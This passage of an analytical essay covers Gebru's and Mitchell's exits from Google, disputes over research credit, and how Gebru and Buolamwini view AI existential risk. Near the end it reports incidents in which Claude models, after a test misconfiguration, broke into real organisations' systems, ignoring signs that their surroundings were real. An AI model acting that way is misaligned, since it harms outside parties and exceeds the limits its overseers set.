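Mitchell's case is less clear. After Gebru left, Mitchell wrote a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory, according to Simonite's sources at Google. The company locked her out in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. It told Axios (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021) that she had taken confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Many companies would dismiss someone for copying confidential files, whatever her research, so her firing is fairly weak evidence of censorship.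 But within three months Google had lost both leaders of a team it used to showcase. On the day Google fired Mitchell, Dean apologised to staff for how he had handled Gebru's departure and promised to grade executives on diversity, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021).

### The "Abuse and Misogynoir Playbook"

"The Abuse and Misogynoir Playbook", a January 2021 essay by MIT researchers Katlyn Turner, Danielle Wood and Catherine D'Ignazio, compares Google's conduct with Amazon's attack on Buolamwini and Raji's audit and places both in a much older pattern. "Misogynoir" is Moya Bailey's term for the combined racism and sexism that Black women face. In VentureBeat's summary of the argument, when a Black woman's work upsets the status quo, people in power first disbelieve it, then discredit her, and over time erase her contribution and rewrite the story. The essay's historical examples go back to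 Phillis Wheatley, the enslaved poet whose authorship white Bostonians doubted in the 1770s.

The Amazon and Google disputes are most alike in their public statements. At both companies, senior executives questioned the quality of critical research by Black women, and many outside experts defended it. But Google employed Gebru and could order her to withdraw her paper, whereas Amazon could only argue with Buolamwini and Raji, who did not work there.

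Other parts fit less well. Turner counted the order as disbelief, arguing that academics retract work mainly when it is false. But the paper was still under review, and withdrawing a submission carries less stigma than retracting a published article. She treated the February reorganisation as erasure, but a person familiar with the matter told VentureBeat that Google had discussed reorganising before. Mitchell, whom Google also fired, is white. The argument was developed after conversations with Gebru, so it is not an independent finding about what happened to her.

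There is a little evidence that Google treated Gebru differently from other researchers whose papers were awkward for the company. Other researchers there told Simonite that papers about AI often met internal objections, but that authors could usually work through them with their managers. Gebru had almost no chance to do so.

### Google's rules on publication

Google's general rules are better evidence of its tolerance for criticism than its treatment of any one person. In December 2020, Dave and Dastin of Reuters reported that the company had added a round of review for papers on "sensitive topics". Three employees said the policy dated from June, five months before the order to Gebru.

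Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) lists the topics, which included China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. A Google researcher who wanted to audit a Google product as *Gender Shades* had audited Microsoft's would therefore have needed extra clearance, which gives some support to Buolamwini's remark about auditing.

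Extra review was not a ban, but some of Google's interventions went beyond the check for trade secrets that any company would want to make. A senior manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a study on content recommendation, while adding that they need not hide the real challenges. Google declined to comment to Reuters. After Gebru left, Google researcher Nicholas Carlini complained in an internal email that company lawyers had played down the problems reported in a paper on language models and removed references to Google's own technology.

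Google then tightened its research review process. In February 2021 Dean promised researchers firmer guidance on the company's "research goals and priorities". A Google source later told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and product teams. One employee familiar with the review process said that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising. If so, Google could host a fair amount of critical research, but had the least room for it on the products most important to its business.

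That April, founding editors of a new AI ethics journal called on industry researchers to disclose who had vetted their papers and how. Readers could then see when a company had influenced the findings, but they would not learn about papers it had blocked. Gebru wanted legal protection for whistleblowers and more money for research outside the companies.

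## Credit, independent research and existential risk since 2021

In May 2021, three months after Google reorganised Gebru's former team, Gebru and Buolamwini were on the same side of another public dispute, this time over a television programme that had covered their subject without mentioning them.

### The "60 Minutes" report

On 16 May 2021, the CBS News programme "60 Minutes" broadcast a segment on police use of facial recognition. It featured two Black men in Detroit whom police had arrested after the software wrongly matched their faces. It also featured Patrick Grother, who had led NIST's 2019 study of face matching, and Clare Garvie, a lawyer at Georgetown University. The segment did not mention Buolamwini, Gebru or Raji, according to Goforth's *‘60 Minutes’ ran a segment on racial bias in facial recognition*.

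Buolamwini had spent many hours helping the producers make the programme and had built a demonstration of face-analysis software for its presenter, Anderson Cooper, according to OrganizeFor's online petition *Black Women Did The Work. Then They Were Denied The Credit*. She suggested that they cover Robert Williams, a Black man whom police had wrongly arrested after a false match, and that they talk to Grother. CBS cancelled her own interview while she was on her way to take a Covid test for it, and Grother appeared in her place.

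The petition, which reached 5,000 signatures, called on CBS to apologise publicly for "erasure and poor communication", adopt a policy of crediting every source willing to be named, and commit to a segment by the end of 2021 on the Black women leading research into algorithmic harms. *Joy Buolamwini and Black Women Scientists’ Research Omitted by 60 Minutes*, a notice on the website of Women Make Movies, a distributor of *Coded Bias*, attributes the call for an apology and credit to Buolamwini, Gebru and Raji together. The petition page warned signers that AJL might receive their contact details, so the organisation was probably closely involved.

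Gebru called the segment a "complete erasure of our work". Raji tweeted that none of it was "due to benign ignorance". Garvie, who had appeared in the segment, said it was "missing a crucial part of the story" because it left out the three women.

CBS News gave its explanation in *An editor's note on our report, "Facial Recognition"*, calling Buolamwini "an important part of the research we did" and saying that its last contact with her had been in February. The producers had since narrowed the story to the technology police were using, the lack of national guidelines and the officers who interpret the matches. Covering these topics and the two men's arrests "took the full time we had". CBS thanked dozens of unnamed sources but did not apologise or promise a crediting policy or another segment. The note did not mention Gebru or Raji.

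CBS had a good reason to feature Grother's study. NIST had tested face matching, which police use to identify suspects, whereas *Gender Shades* and the follow-up audit had tested gender classification. But this does not explain why CBS left out the people whose work had prompted his. According to the petition, the NIST study cites Buolamwini's thesis and her paper with Raji as "motivation", and CBS could have acknowledged that in a sentence. The petition's accusation that CBS excluded the women "deliberately" is harder to support, because producers who narrowed their story without thinking about credit would have made much the same segment.

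Gebru had the weakest individual claim to credit. The petition lists Buolamwini and Tawana Petty, a Detroit organiser against police surveillance, as people the producers had consulted, but does not list Gebru. She also did not co-write either work that the petition cites as motivation for the NIST study. Buolamwini would have had a simpler case if she had asked for credit only for herself, but by including Gebru and Raji she made it a complaint about who gets credit for the whole field.

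### Two independent organisations

Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021, a year after leaving Google, with grants from foundations including MacArthur and Ford. Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) describes it as a group of academics, activists and engineers who base their research on the belief that technology should benefit everyone.

AJL and DAIR overlap, but AJL mainly campaigns against harmful uses of AI, while DAIR tries to do AI research differently. AJL's best-known method is to test a product, name the company and publicise the results through films, testimony and petitions. DAIR brings activists into the research group itself, which fits Gebru's earlier criticism of "parachute research". She also wants to build alternatives. Verso Books, the British publisher of her forthcoming memoir, *Deep Unlearning*, describes her proposal as a "community-rooted,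 distributed system" that serves actual human needs.

Both founders had objected when Amazon helped fund AI fairness research in 2019, but neither objection ruled out all company funding. Black in AI had accepted company money for travel grants. A travel grant gives a sponsor much less influence over research than a salary does, and Gebru had since seen at Google how an employer could use that influence.

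At DAIR, Gebru could publish what she liked about Google, but she no longer had a say in what it sold. Associated Press' *Ex-Google AI skeptic Timnit Gebru starts anew* (2022) calls her "a prominent insider voice" during her time at Google, where her team had helped persuade the company to restrict its face recognition service.

### Gender Shades after five years

The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) celebrated the fifth anniversary of *Gender Shades* in 2023. By then the paper had more than 3,400 citations. AJL's anniversary page includes a photograph of Buolamwini and Gebru holding AJL shields, and a picture of a video call between them, Raji and Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Neither picture is dated, so they are better evidence of a friendly public association than of joint work in 2023.

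On the same page, Buolamwini thanks "all of the collaborators that made Gender Shades possible". AJL says the project began with her master's thesis and that she published the 2018 paper with Gebru, which matches the credits from the time.

AJL gave its first Gender Shades Justice Award to Robert Williams, whose story Buolamwini had recommended to "60 Minutes". A face-matching error had led to his arrest. *Gender Shades* measured a different fault, but the award connected the paper to the wider campaign against police use of the technology.

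AJL also released the original responses from the companies' software, but it stopped sharing the parliamentarians' portraits because European data protection law now covers many of them. Other researchers can check the 2018 calculations but can no longer get the portraits from AJL to test newer products, an example of the conflict between fair testing and privacy that *Saving Face* described.

### Buolamwini on existential risk

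Buolamwini's book *Unmasking AI* came out in October 2023. According to its publisher, Penguin Random House, recent developments in AI seemed to many people "to emerge out of nowhere", but for Buolamwini they had been a long time in the making. Public attention that year had turned to existential risk, the possibility of advanced AI causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on such risks, had published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

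In an excerpt from the book, Buolamwini objected to treating "hypothetical existential harms" as more important than existing ones, because this "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Her argument about priorities could hold even if the existential risk were real, because legislatures have limited time, and time spent on superintelligence can't be used to address wrongful arrests.

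In the same excerpt, she also wrote that she did not believe AI systems by themselves posed an existential risk as superintelligent agents. But she did not object to preventing deadly AI, and she supported a ban on autonomous weapons. She added that if companies feared their products could end humanity, they could show they meant it by not releasing them.

The evidence from 2023 is mixed at best for Buolamwini's argument that attention to one harm displaces attention to another. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered both discrimination and dangerous capabilities. Publicity about extinction may even have helped get AI onto the agenda, which would have benefited people working on either problem. Companies with products to sell can also find either side of this debate convenient, including Buolamwini's, though that doesn't make her wrong. In November 2023, Nick Clegg,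 then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out "proximate challenges".

She returned to the subject in the Center for Humane Technology's *No One is Immune to AI Harms with Dr. Joy Buolamwini* (2023), where she challenged technology leaders who advocate "alignment" and argued that some companies were hypocritical about bias. Alignment usually means making AI systems act as people intend. Her earlier account of the "coded gaze" points to a difficulty with this aim, since a system can do exactly what its makers intend and still harm people they overlooked.

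### Gebru on existential risk

Gebru has been harsher, and her best-documented recent remarks are from three years later. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, broadcast by Democracy Now! on 1 October 2026, she accused Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent". She said they were lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws. "What is actually happening is regulatory capture," she said, meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. According to the programme's summary, she considered claims about existential risk "overblown".

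The timing gave her charge some force. Two days earlier, executives including Musk, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had joined President Trump at the White House to sign voluntary safety standards, according to Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. Trump praised the executives and promised to keep America's "very big lead". The arrangement suited any company that wanted credit for caution without much legal obligation.

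She explained her reasoning at more length in a podcast interview with Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*. AI leaders promise utopia and warn of apocalypse, and she thought the combination carried a "coded message" that people will be safe only if the right men control the technology. She linked this to the companies' planned stock market listings and their interest in defence contracts. She also thought the companies were now using the danger as an excuse not to go public. This was not true of Anthropic, whose shares began trading two weeks after the podcast appeared.

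Gebru's distrust goes back to at least 2015. She told Duran that she asked Musk that year whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk, and he answered that climate change would not kill every single human, but AI could. The two were partly using the term differently. Musk meant extinction, while Gebru was asking why a danger already under way seemed to worry him less.

Gebru claims both that companies gain from frightening people about AI and that the danger is imaginary. Companies can certainly gain this way, but a warning can be both profitable and true, so the executives' motives don't establish the second claim. For that she relies on a technical judgement that "magical machine gods don't exist". This judgement is more convincing against the grandest marketing than against the more ordinary possibility that software could become too capable for people to control without being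 magical or godlike. Given how capable models had become by late 2026, "faulty, unreliable" is an incomplete description of them.

### Where the two women differ

Buolamwini and Gebru both reject putting speculation about superintelligence ahead of people whom AI is already harming. Both also distrust companies that warn about a technology while selling it. Buolamwini asks those companies to act on their stated fears, which allows that the fears may be sincere. Gebru usually treats these fears as part of the sales pitch. She names investors such as Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, and she told Duran that arguing with journalists about machine gods felt like living in "a zombie apocalypse".

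They have also dealt with governments differently. Buolamwini has testified to Congress and asked it for new rules, and in 2023 she complained about what lawmakers were focusing on. Gebru worries that governments will write new rules on the industry's terms, so she stresses liability under existing laws. These approaches are compatible, since a legislature can pass a moratorium on police face recognition while courts apply existing discrimination law. Some of the difference in tone may be because Buolamwini was writing three years earlier, before AI companies' plans for enormous stock market listings gave critics an obvious target.

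### Replies from people who fear extinction

Gebru's charge of regulatory capture fits executives better than it fits David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal who founded the nonprofit Evitable. Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026) reports that he wants regulation and moratoriums to halt the growth of AI's computing power and complexity, because "we need to mitigate the risk of extinction". A halt would severely harm the companies Gebru accuses. Gebru could reply that wealthy technology investors have funded much of the campaign against existential risk, but their interests would not refute Krueger's argument.

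He argues that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to supervise it, citing companies' own reports that their models had got around the limits of tests and broken into other systems. Anthropic described four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic judged that the models had ignored signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

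These incidents support parts of both accounts. Krueger can argue that a model capable of breaking into a company is dangerous when its makers cannot reliably keep it within a test's limits. Gebru can argue that a company set up a test badly, harmed outsiders and should answer for it under ordinary law. A capable system is not safe just because it is unreliable, and Gebru's description of the technology as faulty is closer to Krueger's complaint than the argument over superintelligence makes it seem.

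Both kinds of harm also call for scrutiny by people the companies do not control. Someone checking whether a model breaks out of a test needs access to the product and freedom to publish bad results, just as Buolamwini and Gebru did in 2017. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that six companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month under the White House commitments. That goes further than self-policing, but an auditor whom a company chooses and pays has more to lose from embarrassing it than an independent one. Neither Microsoft nor IBM had commissioned the *Gender Shades* audit. *Saving Face* warns that companies may fix only what auditors test, and that applies here too, perhaps with more serious consequences.

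### Recent work and recognition

On 30 September 2026 Gebru won a Right Livelihood Award, often called the "Alternative Nobel". The philanthropist Jakob von Uexkull created the prize in 1980, and the four 2026 recipients came from 200 nominations in 72 countries, according to Associated Press' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026). The citation in Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) covers much more than the audit that first made her widely known, honouring her for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" and for technology rooted in "justice, lived experience and human agency". Right Livelihood scheduled the ceremony for 1 December in Stockholm, according to its *2026 Award Presentation* (2026).

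Gebru has also finished a memoir, *Deep Unlearning*, which is due in the United States on 16 February 2027. Simon & Schuster describes it as part memoir and part manifesto, following her from fleeing the Ethiopian-Eritrean war as a child to her jobs at Apple, Microsoft and Google. Neither the American nor the British publisher mentions Buolamwini or *Gender Shades* in its description. The omission probably reflects how publishers are marketing the book during a debate about large language models, and it is weak evidence of how Gebru tells the story in the book.

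Buolamwini's public work has stayed closer to the subject of their paper. While touring for the fifth anniversary of *Coded Bias*, she recorded a live interview for PRINT Magazine's *Design Matters*, published in July 2026. She told the audience that travellers have the right to refuse face scans at airports, though most don't know it. She also said that more inclusive data had not been enough to solve the problem she started with, because "accurate systems can be abused", so people also had to ask which technologies they wanted.
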